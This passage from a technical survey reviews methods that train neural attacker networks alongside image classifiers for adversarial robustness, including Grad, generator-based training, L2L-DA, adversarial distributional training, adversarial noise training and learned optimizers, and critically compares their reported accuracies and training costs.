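| 2-Step | 805.1 | 7.6 | 22.4 |
| PGD | 1,310.8 | 12.3 | 36.4 |

Grad takes 53% less time than PGD training, and 2-Step takes 39% less. Grad runs two pairs of classifier passes where ten-step PGD runs eleven, which would suggest a speed-up of more than five times, but the measured speed-up is only 2.1 times.

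Much of the difference must come from the attacker, a large network that works at full resolution. Two pairs of classifier passes should take about 213 seconds, so about 400 of Grad's 617.5 seconds are spent on something else. But Naive uses nearly the same network and takes only 187 seconds more than ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues don't break the times down, so it is unclear why adding one gradient made an epoch 324 seconds longer.

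The accuracy and time baselines also seem to come from different methods. The time measured for PGD training is consistent with ten steps, while Mądry and colleagues used seven. Based on the number of passes, seven steps would take about 950 seconds per epoch on the same machine. Grad would save about 35% of that time, and 2-Step, the most robust of the three attackers, only about 16%.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the training time with a slim attacker, which shrinks the image inside the network and enlarges it again at the end. An epoch with slim Grad took about 480 seconds. Training was unstable at first. They suspected that shrinking the image lost information, and stabilized training by also passing the input directly to the last layer. The classifier trained against slim Grad had 53.02% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly more than with the full attacker, but only 42.72% under C&W, compared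 with 53.5% for the full version. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made slim Grad look like the better design. Slim 2-Step did worse, with 75.36% clean accuracy and 46.12% under PGD-20.

### The variant with adversarial interpolation

The highest numbers come from combining Grad with *adversarial interpolation training*. As *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) describes it, the attack perturbs an image to move its internal features toward those of a different, randomly perturbed image, rather than to raise the classification loss. The training label also changes. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, half of the label's weight stays on the correct class and the other half is spread evenly over every class except the second image's. If the two images belong to different classes of CIFAR-10, the correct class ends up with about 0.56, the second image's class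 with 0, and each of the other eight with about 0.06.

The original method finds the perturbation with a single FGSM-like step. Jiang and colleagues used Grad for this step instead, with the gradient of the similarity between the two images' features as input. They report 91.65% clean accuracy and 79.20% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 90.43% and 67.84% for the original method. The PGD-100 accuracy would be 27 points higher than 2-Step achieved with ordinary labels, and clean accuracy would also be higher.

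This is their claim, and later attacks on interpolation training put it in doubt. Their own results also give reason for doubt. C&W was a weaker attack than PGD on the Grad-trained classifier with ordinary labels, but clearly stronger with interpolation, where a 100-step version brought accuracy down to 73.46%. C&W works on the differences between class scores, so the ordinary training loss may have become a poor guide to this classifier's adversarial examples. They give no accuracy for this variant under its own attacker, which was the most informative test of the other two.

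### A generator without the gradient

Wang and Yu left the gradient out on purpose. They thought that feeding it in, as Lee and colleagues had, complicates the generator's updates. They were also mainly interested in black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the classifier's parameters. They believed they were the first to study training an attack generator and a classifier jointly, although Hamm and Mehra had done so in 2017.

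Their generator G takes the image and ends in a tanh function scaled by ε, just like Naive. Both networks start from random weights and train on one objective:

F(θ, φ) = Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + λ · Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + ε · G(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The classifier is trained to minimize F and the generator to maximize it. The first sum is the loss on clean images, which doesn't depend on the generator. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, so clean and perturbed images count equally. Jiang and colleagues trained their classifiers only on perturbed images.

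When Wang and Yu updated both networks simultaneously, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training settled at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, even though a few more gradient steps on φ would have made it stronger. They made two changes in response.

One was to add Hamm and Mehra's penalty on the gradient with respect to the *generator's* weights, (γ/2) · ‖∇_φ F‖², to the classifier's objective. They set γ to 0.01, a hundredth of the value Hamm and Mehra had used.

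A small game that Jiang and colleagues use to illustrate cycling shows why this can help. One player chooses x to lower the product xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The game has a resting point at (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 0) and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.0001, they circle the resting point and drift outward very slowly, because each step follows a straight line off the circle. With the penalty, the first player minimizes xy + (γ/2)x², since the gradient of xy with respect to y is x. The extra term pulls x toward zero. With γ = 0.01, the players spiral inward, and their distance to (0, 0) halves about every 22 turns. The inward pull outweighs the outward drift as long as γ is larger than the step size.

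In a deep network, the gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives. To avoid computing them, Wang and Yu approximate the gradient. They move the generator slightly along its own gradient, compute the classifier's gradient before and after the move, and scale up the difference. The classifier then trains roughly as if the generator had taken one more gradient step of size 0.01, which was also the generator's learning rate on two of their datasets.

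The other change gave the generator five gradient steps for every classifier step, all on the same batch. Repeating the batch lets the generator fit those images closely before the classifier trains on them. On MNIST, more generator steps improved robustness further, and Wang and Yu went up to 25 per classifier step.

### How robust was the result?

Wang and Yu tested with PGD-10 at ε = 8/256. The "wide" classifier below has ten times as many filters in each convolutional layer as the small one:

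| Classifier | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Unaltered images | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| Small | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| Small | Generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| Wide | Unaltered images | 94.69% | 62.36% | 1.08% |
| Wide | PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
| Wide | Generator | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |

On the small classifier, training with the generator seems to do better than PGD training under PGD attack, but this result is doubtful because Wang and Yu contradict their own numbers by writing that the PGD-trained network did best under that attack. PGD training leads by more than ten points on the wide classifier and by 92.92% to 87.09% on MNIST. Baytaş and Deb also read the work as showing no gain in robust accuracy over PGD training, but much higher clean accuracy.

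The attack may also have been milder than that of Jiang and colleagues. Wang and Yu rescale the pixels to run from −1 to 1. For MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they state that ε refers to the original scale from 0 to 1, but for CIFAR-10 they don't. If ε applied to the rescaled pixels, the perturbations were half as large. That would help explain why FGSM left their undefended wide classifier with 62.36% accuracy, but the undefended wide network of Mądry and colleagues with only 32.7%. The 44.28% here and the 51.17% for Grad are therefore not directly comparable.

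A milder attack would not explain the robustness, though, because the same PGD-10 reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to about 1%. Wang and Yu also tested a version of *ensemble adversarial training*, which trains a classifier on perturbations computed once against other, already trained networks. On CIFAR-10, that classifier reached 11.35% accuracy under PGD-10, 33 points lower than the one trained against a generator that kept adapting.

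On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained classifier was usually more accurate than the PGD-trained one under transfer attacks. For example, under PGD perturbations from a separately trained PGD network, the generator-trained classifier kept 74.04% accuracy and the PGD-trained one kept 55.72%. Most of that gap was already present on clean images, since the attack lowered the two classifiers' accuracy by similar amounts, 17 and 20 points respectively.

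### Varying what the generator receives

Wang and Yu then varied the generator. Two versions took the image, one with 8 filters in its first layer and one with 64. A third took only random numbers, and a fourth only the label, so that it could produce just ten perturbations, one per class. All the figures below are accuracies of the small CIFAR-10 classifier. The first two columns of figures show it under a generator trained against fixed weights, and the last shows it under PGD-10 after joint training with that kind of generator:

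| Generator's input | Undefended, under generator | Generator-trained, under new generator | After joint training, under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8 filters | 31.07% | 74.66% | 33.56% |
| Image, 64 filters | 6.08% | 53.68% | 33.38% |
| Random numbers | 45.27% | 85.91% | 35.16% |
| Label | 11.17% | 81.46% | 37.70% |

A generator that takes only the image as input, without the classifier's gradient, can be a strong attack when the classifier isn't being updated. With 64 filters, it came close to PGD on the undefended classifier. Even ten fixed perturbations reduced accuracy from 91.59% to 11.17%.

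The middle column shows that training against an image-only generator did not keep the classifier safe even from that kind of attack. A new image-only generator, trained after the classifier's weights were fixed, lowered its accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. PGD training did much better on this test. None of the four generators lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by more than about five percentage points.

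The four generators differ greatly in strength against a fixed classifier, but the classifiers trained with them all ended up surprisingly close, between 33% and 38% (last column). The generator that received only random numbers did slightly better than the two that received the image. Wang and Yu suggest that the results may be close because all four generators build their output with similar layers.

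Something other than the input had a larger effect. The main result of 44.28% came from the same small classifier and, by default, an image generator with 64 filters, but that combination reached only 33.38% in the comparison of generators. Wang and Yu do not explain this eleven-point difference, which is more than twice the spread between the four designs. They conclude that the step sizes and number of steps for each network seem to affect the outcome more than the generator's architecture does.

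### Why this generator did not fail as Naive did

The Naive attacker and Wang and Yu's generator take the same input and produce the same kind of output, yet training against Naive left a classifier with 0.01% accuracy, while training against Wang and Yu's generator left one with 44.28%. The size of the classifier doesn't explain the gap, because Wang and Yu's generator also worked with a wide classifier. Nor does an attacker need to keep the image at full resolution. Wang and Yu's generator shrinks it twice, although Jiang and colleagues suspected that shrinking destabilized their slim attacker. Missing information about the image or the label can't by itself make training fail, since a generator fed random numbers still produced a classifier with 35% accuracy under PGD.

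The main remaining difference is how the two networks trained together. In Naive, the attacker took one step per classifier step, and no penalty restrained the classifier. Wang and Yu saw the classifier overpower the generator in a similar set-up, so Naive's 94.53% clean accuracy and lack of robustness are what one would expect.

The extra generator steps look more important than the penalty. Hamm and Mehra's much heavier penalty had not made their CIFAR-10 classifier robust to FGSM, but this is only a hint, because their attacker was a simpler network. Wang and Yu did not run their method without the penalty, or with the penalty and a single generator step. Jiang and colleagues did not give Naive more steps, and neither paper tested it with five steps per batch, which would settle the matter.

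If this explanation is right, an attacker doesn't need the classifier's gradient as an input, but it still needs the gradient for training, because the loss must propagate back through the classifier to update φ. Grad gets information about the current θ from one extra gradient per batch, while an image-only generator gets it by training until φ has adapted to θ.

The second route takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, each classifier step in Wang and Yu's scheme involves five pairs of classifier passes for the generator, plus at least one pair each for the clean loss, the adversarial loss and the penalty. The total is at least eight pairs, not counting passes through the generator, while PGD training with seven steps needs eight. With 25 generator steps, as on MNIST, the total rises to at least 28, more than twice that of ten-step PGD. Wang and Yu report no running times, but by this count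 their generator saves no computation over the search it replaces, whereas Grad needs only two pairs.

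## 2019–2021: attackers that learn a distribution of perturbations

For a fixed classifier, the Grad attacker of Jiang and colleagues always returns the same perturbation for the same image, whereas PGD can return different ones because it varies its starting point. From 2019, several groups gave the attacker network random numbers as an extra input so that it could produce different perturbations of the same image.

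Researchers worried that a classifier trained on one attack learns to resist that attack and little else, as the FGSM-trained network had. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue that even PGD with random starts covers too little of the ε-ball. They ran PGD repeatedly on 100 test images against an undefended classifier. The perturbations it found for an image were on average 1.56 apart in Euclidean distance, while samples from a distribution they had learned were 1.95 apart. Two perturbations that move every pixel value up or down by ε at random would be about 2.5 apart, if ε was 8/255 as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments. Mądry and colleagues had described the end points of their own PGD restarts as far apart. The difference between 1.56 and 1.95 is modest, and only the accuracy of the trained classifiers can show whether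 it matters.

The idea of training on varied attacks was older. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer suggested occasionally pausing the classifier's training to train a set of generators against it, each aimed at a different wrong class, and then adding the generators' output to the classifier's training data. A single generator can also produce varied attacks if part of its input is random. In one example from *NAG* (2017), which deals only with attacks, four perturbations from one generator made GoogLeNet assign four different wrong labels to the same image.

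### What random input can and cannot do

The earlier two-point example shows why variety might help. The attacker applied one perturbation to both points, and the classifier cancelled it by adding a constant to its score. Suppose the attacker instead draws (−0.1, −0.1) or (0.1, 0.1) at random, each half the time. A constant that lowers the loss under one perturbation raises it under the other, so the classifier's best constant is zero. The mean logistic loss is then 0.626, the same as under the best single perturbation, but the attacker and classifier no longer keep countering each other's last move.

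But training a generator only to raise the classifier's loss does not produce such a mix. For any distribution p over the permitted perturbations,

mean over δ drawn from p of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

The two sides are equal only if p puts all its weight on worst-case perturbations. If there is only one, the best generator always returns that perturbation, whatever its random input. When two perturbations tie, as in the example, every mix of them gives the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor an even mix. A method that needs varied perturbations therefore has to reward variety separately or build it into the network.

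### L2L-DA and the rerun of its code

Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced L2L-DA in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. Its generator takes random noise along with the image and the classifier's gradient. As in the 2-Step variant of Jiang and colleagues, the generator runs repeatedly, each time building on the perturbation made so far. It learns to raise the classifier's loss, and a *diversity loss* pushes it to produce different perturbations from different noise.

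Jang and colleagues report that this training made classifiers more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under both white-box and black-box attacks. Xiong and Hsieh then ran the released code with its recommended settings, to compare it with a learned optimizer of their own. They used ten attack steps for every method. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, which included PGD-100 and C&W:

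| Dataset and classifier | Clean, PGD training | Clean, L2L-DA | Worst case, PGD training | Worst case, L2L-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 99.17% | 98.76% | 94.28% | 93.16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 81.11% | 77.47% | 40.75% | 34.27% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 86.28% | 85.30% | 45.13% | 44.19% |

L2L-DA did worse than PGD training in every column, on both clean and attacked images. The differences of about one point on MNIST and the wide residual network are small and should be treated with caution. Xiong and Hsieh trained each classifier five times and reported the lowest accuracy, which penalizes a method whose results vary between runs. They were also promoting a rival method. The gap of 6.5 points on VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, is harder to dismiss, though the recommended settings may not have suited that network.

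Their tests of L2L-DA as an attack support the same conclusion. Ten steps of the L2L-DA attacker lowered accuracy less than ten steps of PGD on all five adversarially trained classifiers in each of the three set-ups, including those trained with L2L-DA itself. The gap was between 0.25 and 2.5 percentage points. The wide residual network trained with L2L-DA, for instance, had 47.16% accuracy under the learned attack and 45.47% under PGD-10. The Grad attacker, by contrast, had beaten PGD-20 on the classifier trained with it, using a single gradient.

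The diversity loss may be part of the reason, since it can pull the generator away from the most damaging perturbation. Xiong and Hsieh instead blame the convolutional generator. They argue that its 500,944 parameters make it hard to train and that its design captures the long-term course of the search poorly.

L2L-DA was also slow, at 1,972 seconds per epoch. Xiong and Hsieh's own learned optimizer took 268.5 seconds, and they say it roughly doubles the time of PGD training. If all these times come from the same set-up, L2L-DA takes about fifteen times as long as PGD training, the method it was meant to improve on.

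### Adding entropy to the objective

Dong and colleagues changed the inner problem itself. Adversarial Distributional Training looks for the worst *distribution* of perturbations around each image:

min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of [ max over p of ( mean over δ drawn from p of L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · H(p) ) ]

H(p) is the *entropy* of p, which is larger the more evenly p spreads over the ε-ball, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without it, p would concentrate on the single worst perturbation, and the objective would be the ordinary adversarial training objective.

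If p can be any distribution, the density that solves the inner problem is proportional to exp(L/λ), so perturbations with a high loss get more weight, but those with a slightly lower loss still get some. The distribution concentrates on the worst perturbation as λ approaches zero, and approaches uniform random noise, a very weak attack, as λ grows. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) also uses an entropy term and trains on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to the training image.

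Dong and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.01. Larger values generally gave more varied perturbations and a more robust classifier, but robustness fell when λ became too large.

With this change, a small loss no longer guarantees robustness over the whole ε-ball, because the loss is now a *mean* rather than a worst case, and perturbations that p rarely produces may still fool the classifier.

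### One distribution per image, or one network for all

Dong and colleagues solved the inner problem in three ways. The first uses no attacker network. Each image gets its own distribution,

δ = ε · tanh(μ + σ · r)

where r is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel value, and the tanh keeps the result inside the ε-ball. The search adjusts μ and σ, which set the centre and spread for each pixel value. Because the randomness is all in r, the classifier's gradient can pass through the formula to μ and σ. Every training step starts the search afresh and takes seven steps with five noise samples each, so it needs 35 gradients per image. This made training nearly five times slower than with seven-step PGD.

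The second is an amortized version, in which one generator outputs μ and σ for every image. Jiang and colleagues had found that the image alone gave poor results, so this generator also receives two classifier gradients, one computed at the clean image and one at its FGSM-perturbed version. Each training step draws one perturbation per image from the distribution, then updates the classifier to lower the loss and the generator to raise the loss plus the entropy term. This requires three forward-backward passes through the classifier per batch, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. The measured training time was about half that of PGD training, a smaller saving than the pass count suggests, because the generator is also a large network.

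The third way, also amortized, drops the Gaussian form. The generator receives 64 random numbers along with the image and the two gradients, and turns them directly into a perturbation. This allows distributions of almost any shape, but the entropy no longer has a formula. Dong and colleagues therefore train a third network, q, to recover the random numbers z from the perturbation. They use the following bound, in which c is a constant:

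H(p) ≥ mean over z of log q(z | δ) + c

If the generator ignored z, its perturbations would contain no information about z, and q could predict z no better than chance. Rewarding the generator when q predicts z correctly therefore pushes it to produce different perturbations from different random numbers.

### How much the distribution adds

The main CIFAR-10 tests used a wide residual network and ε = 8/255. In the "worst case" column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all six attacks that Dong and colleagues ran, which did not include AutoAttack.

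| Trained against | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 50.23% | 48.26% |
| Gaussian, one per image | 86.89% | 51.69% | 52.49% | 50.56% |
| Gaussian, from a generator | 87.82% | 51.26% | 51.75% | 50.04% |
| Free form, from a generator | 88.00% | 51.23% | 52.65% | 49.81% |
| One perturbation, from a generator | 88.15% | 47.14% | 49.22% | – |

The last row is the most informative about learned attackers. Dong and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Jiang and colleagues without their code and failed. They then trained that method with their own settings and the same generator architecture. The classifier had 47.14% accuracy under PGD-100, about two points less than with PGD training, although Jiang and colleagues had claimed a clear advantage over PGD.

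The Gaussian generator, which differs from the single-perturbation version mainly in learning a distribution, did four points better. Its accuracy was lower only on clean images and under FGSM. This would be expected if training on one perturbation per image makes a classifier resist only a narrow kind of attack. But Dong and colleagues chose these settings for their own method, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

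Amortizing the search with a generator made training roughly ten times faster than searching separately for each image. It lowered worst-case accuracy by only 0.5 points with the Gaussian generator and 0.75 points with the free-form one. Dong and colleagues suspect that a generator of limited capacity cannot find suitable perturbations for every input.

The amortization gap was much larger against an undefended classifier. PGD-20 and the separate Gaussian searches both reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, but newly trained generators reduced it only to 9.24% and 9.83%. Against the PGD-trained classifier, all four attacks left accuracy between 49.97% and 50.46%. A robust classifier's gradients may change less within the ε-ball, which would make the two gradients given to the generator a better guide to the worst perturbation. If so, a generator would be weakest early in training, before the classifier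 has become robust.

Dong and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs without backpropagation. Against its strongest version, the three distribution-trained classifiers had between 55.67% and 56.27% accuracy, compared with 54.37% for the PGD-trained one. All four accuracies are higher than under white-box attacks, so there is no sign of gradient masking in this test.

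The gain over PGD training depends on how well the PGD baseline is tuned. When Dong and colleagues adopted a stronger training recipe, with early stopping and better weight decay, a PGD-trained network reached 54.20% accuracy under PGD-100. Their three methods reached 55.01%, 54.58% (the Gaussian generator) and 54.43%, so the Gaussian generator's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4. On clean images, the two amortized versions were still nearly one point more accurate than the PGD-trained network.

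The lead was larger with the loss from TRADES, a method that penalizes differences between the classifier's predictions on clean and perturbed images. At the usual penalty weight, worst-case accuracy was 52.64% for TRADES alone and between 53.66% and 54.21% with learned distributions. So the distributions probably help, but only by about a percentage point against good baselines. The stronger argument for a generator is that it matched or slightly beat PGD training in half the time.

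### Noise learned for image corruptions

PGD is a strong attack inside the ε-ball, so a learned attacker has little room to improve on it. Classifiers also fail on corruptions that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise, snow, fog and compression. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) tested whether standard adversarial training protects against these. The test used ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. ResNet50, a common image classifier, was 39.2% accurate on the benchmark after ordinary training and 29.1% accurate after adversarial training.

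Their alternative, Adversarial Noise Training, uses an attacker with far less freedom than the others. Its generator receives only random numbers, not the image or a gradient. All four of its layers are 1×1 convolutions, which never combine neighbouring pixels, so the noise at each pixel depends only on the random numbers drawn for that pixel. The generator solves

max over φ of the mean over (x, y) and z of L( f(clip(x + g(z))), y ), with ‖g(z)‖ = ε

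ε is a Euclidean length, and "clip" keeps the pixels in their valid range. The generator determines the kind of noise but not its strength, because a final rescaling gives every sample the same length. This avoids the problem Lee and colleagues had with c_g, since a perturbation cannot shrink to nothing or grow until it erases the picture. The variety comes from drawing the noise independently at every pixel, without a separate diversity term.

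The learned noise was a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. It fooled an undefended ResNet50 at a median length of 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

Rusak and colleagues alternate between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, to preserve clean accuracy. The current generator perturbs another 30%, and randomly chosen earlier generators, saved at intervals, perturb the remaining 20%. This *replay*, borrowed from reinforcement learning, is meant to stop the classifier from forgetting how to resist earlier noise. Nguyen and colleagues had kept a growing store of perturbed images for the same purpose, but a saved generator takes little space and can produce new noise whenever training needs it.

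Training also pauses at regular intervals while a new generator trains from scratch against the current classifier. The new generator then replaces the old one. Rusak and colleagues call this crucial, because a generator that keeps training from its old weights can get stuck at a local optimum.

These are ResNet50's accuracies on ImageNet-C. The last column leaves out the noise corruptions, which resemble what some of the classifiers saw in training:

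| Training | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, with replay | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, without replay | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Learned noise raised accuracy by 11.9 points over ordinary training, but plain Gaussian noise of well-chosen strength raised it by 10.2. Without replay, learned noise did slightly worse than Gaussian noise. On corruptions other than noise, AugMix, which trains on random combinations of ordinary image edits, did better than both. On a corrupted version of MNIST, learned and Gaussian noise gave similar results.

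The defence worked much better against its own kind of attack. Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators from scratch against each finished classifier. The median noise length needed to fool the classifier was 15.7 after ordinary training, 31.8 after training with Gaussian noise and 95.4 after Adversarial Noise Training. Wang and Yu's classifier had lost 37 points of accuracy to a newly trained generator. The restarts, the replay and the narrow range of attacks probably explain the difference, since a generator that can only choose how to distribute noise at each pixel has far fewer options than one that can draw a different pattern for each image.

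ImageNet-C does not contain the worst possible noise, so training against such noise helps on the benchmark only to the extent that it resembles the benchmark's corruptions. This may explain why a large increase in attack strength brought only a small gain over training with Gaussian noise. Resistance to noise is also not the same as resistance to adversarial examples. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained against learned noise had 28.6% accuracy, compared with 28.1% after Gaussian training and 58.5% after ordinary adversarial training.

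### Several ε-balls at once

PGD training also falls short when the attacker can choose between different limits on the perturbation. The usual ε-ball is an ℓ∞ limit, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and an ℓ1 limit to the sum of all absolute changes. The three allow very different attacks. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, used an ℓ1 limit that would let an attacker change seven pixel values from 0 to 1 if the rest stayed the same. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ1 attacks had 80.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks but 0.0% under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

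The obvious remedy is to run all three attacks on every image and train on the strongest, or on all of them. A related method, Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), combines the three limits in a single search. All of these methods require a lot of computation. Madaan and colleagues reduced it by drawing one of the three attacks at random for each batch. They also added a *consistency loss*, which penalizes the classifier if its predictions differ between the clean image, the attacked image and a third version with added noise.

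A *meta noise generator* produces that third version from the image and random numbers. It is not a learned attacker in the sense used so far, because it trains to *lower* the classifier's loss under attack. Each training step has four parts:

1. The randomly chosen attack, a hand-made one such as PGD, perturbs the batch.
2. A temporary copy of the classifier takes one training step on the generator's noisy images.
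3. The generator updates φ to lower the copy's loss on the attacked images from the first part.
4. The real classifier trains on the attacked images and the consistency loss, using new noisy images from the updated generator.

The third part works because the copy's weights depend on the noisy images, and these depend on φ. Write L_att for the loss on attacked images, L_gen for the loss on the generator's images and α for the step size. For a small step, the copy's loss is approximately

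L_att(θ) − α · (∇L_att · ∇L_gen)

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients with respect to θ. The generator lowers this by making the inner product large. In other words, it learns to produce images on which ordinary training would move the classifier in the same direction as training on the attacks. Hamm and Mehra had also differentiated through an anticipated step, but theirs was a step by an opponent.

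Here are the CIFAR-10 results. In the "worst of three" column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks:

| Training | Worst of three | Average of three | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack only | 25.6% | 41.9% | 4.5 |
| Strongest of three attacks | 39.7% | 54.1% | 16.3 |
| MSD | 42.7% | 53.6% | 16.7 |
| One random attack per batch | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 |
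| … with consistency loss and random noise | 40.6% | 55.4% | 6.8 |
| … with consistency loss and the generator | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 |

The full method takes half as long as MSD and has higher average accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Most of the improvement comes from parts simpler than the generator. Drawing attacks at random saves the time, and the consistency loss with plain Gaussian noise raises worst-case accuracy by 5.6 points. Replacing that noise with the generator's adds 0.8 points in the worst case and 1.8 on average. On SVHN, the generator adds 3.1 points in the worst case and 3.9 on average.

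Madaan and colleagues also tested Adversarial Noise Training against these attacks. On CIFAR-10, the trained model's accuracy was 0.0% under each of the three, so training with learned noise but no adversarial examples gave no protection at these perturbation sizes.

Learned networks might be most useful where nobody has designed a good attack to train on. Madaan and colleagues came closest to testing this with *spatial attacks*, which move or rotate the image and so fall outside all three limits. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with the generator, but without spatial attacks, had 52.4% accuracy under them, compared with 54.3% for training on the strongest of the three attacks. On SVHN, the generator-trained classifier had 65.0% accuracy, compared with at most 58.7% for the alternatives.

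When Madaan and colleagues added a hand-made spatial attack to the training set, accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points, to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on SVHN. This was far more than the generator added under the three ordinary kinds of attack. Similarly, Gaussian noise had provided most of the benefit on ImageNet-C. Later work on unknown attacks has also kept using hand-made ones. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) trains on a pool of existing attacks and, in each epoch, treats all but one as known.

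## 2020: learning the update rule

The attackers described so far output a whole perturbation, in one pass or a few, and hand-made searches such as PGD remained hard to beat. Xiong and Hsieh's attacker takes ten gradient steps, as PGD does, but a small network replaces only the formula that turns each gradient into a step. Such a *learned optimizer* gets a new gradient for every image at every step, so it has far less to learn than an attack generator.

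### Optimizers that are themselves trained

The idea came from work on training ordinary networks. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues replaced the usual update formula with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory, called the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. The LSTM receives the gradient for one weight and returns the change to that weight. The same small LSTM is used for every weight, with a separate hidden state for each, so it can react to that weight's past gradients. They trained it to lower the sum of the losses over all steps of a run, because the final loss alone gives the earlier steps too little signal. On a small MNIST network, the LSTM beat Adam and the other standard methods they tried. It failed when they switched the network from sigmoid units to ReLU units, which are now more common.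 According to *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), the LSTM handled runs of 200 steps well, but the loss rose dramatically in much longer ones.

Neither weakness matters much in adversarial training. The inner loop has about ten steps, and the optimizer only has to work on one classifier and one set of training images, both of which are used to train it.

### A rule with 120 parameters

Xiong and Hsieh changed the update rule because of their line-search test on MNIST. Better step sizes raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point but took too long to find. A trained rule might choose good steps without a search.

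Their optimizer is a plain recurrent network, simpler than an LSTM. It treats each of an image's pixel values separately. Let uₜ be the loss gradient for one pixel value at step t, and hₜ a hidden state of ten numbers. The step sₜ and the next hidden state are

sₜ = tanh( V hₜ )

hₜ₊₁ = tanh( P uₜ + W hₜ )

and the perturbation then changes as in PGD:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + sₜ )

P and V have ten entries each and W has a hundred, which gives 120 parameters. All pixels and images share these parameters, but each pixel value has its own hidden state.

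PGD is close to a special case of this rule. If W is zero and the entries of P are very large, the hidden state depends only on the sign of the gradient, and V turns it into a step of fixed size in that direction. With other weights, the rule can take smaller steps where the gradient is small, or keep moving a pixel in a direction in which several gradients have pointed.

In the equations as printed, the step sₜ depends on hₜ, which doesn't yet contain the gradient uₜ. The first hidden state is zero, so the first step is zero too, and the tenth gradient comes too late to affect the perturbation. This may only be an indexing error.

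Xiong and Hsieh removed the *bias terms*, constants that a standard recurrent network adds inside each tanh. At a maximum, the gradient is zero. If the hidden state is also zero, a bias b inside the first tanh would make the next step tanh(b), which moves the pixel away from the maximum. Training could drive b to zero, but they considered this unlikely with only ten steps. The argument applies mainly to pixels whose worst value lies inside the permitted range. At the edge of the ε-ball, the gradient usually isn't zero, and the clip holds the pixel in place as long as the step points outward.

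Another benefit of removing the biases is that reversing all the gradients exactly reverses all the steps, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). PGD has the same symmetry. With biases, training could skew the rule toward brightening pixels rather than darkening them, whatever the gradient was.

This attacker can store almost nothing about particular images or the classifier. Unlike Grad's convolutional layers, it can coordinate neighbouring pixels only through the gradient. But like Grad, it doesn't go out of date as easily as an image-only generator.

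### Training the rule with the classifier

For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. Add very weak Gaussian noise to the images and set all hidden states to zero.
2. Compute the gradients, let the optimizer turn them into steps, and clip the result. Repeat this until the optimizer has taken ten steps, recording the loss after each.
3. Update φ to raise a weighted sum of the ten losses, and update θ to lower the loss on the final images.

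The optimizer's objective is

Σₜ wₜ · L( f(x + δₜ), y ), with wₜ = t and t from 1 to 10

Xiong and Hsieh found that counting the loss at every step worked better than counting only the last step, even though the classifier trains only on the final images. Counting the earlier steps teaches the optimizer to raise the loss quickly. Andrychowicz and colleagues had given every step the same weight. With wₜ = t, the last step has 18% of the total weight and the last three have 49%.

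The two networks therefore no longer optimize the same quantity. A rule that raises the loss by 0.2 after each of the first four steps but lowers it by 0.1 after the tenth would score better with these weights, although its final perturbation would be weaker.

### TRADES

Xiong and Hsieh also put their optimizer inside TRADES, which changes what the inner loop searches for. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean inputs. The other, the *boundary error*, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

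min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · ( max over δ in the ε-ball of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ) ]

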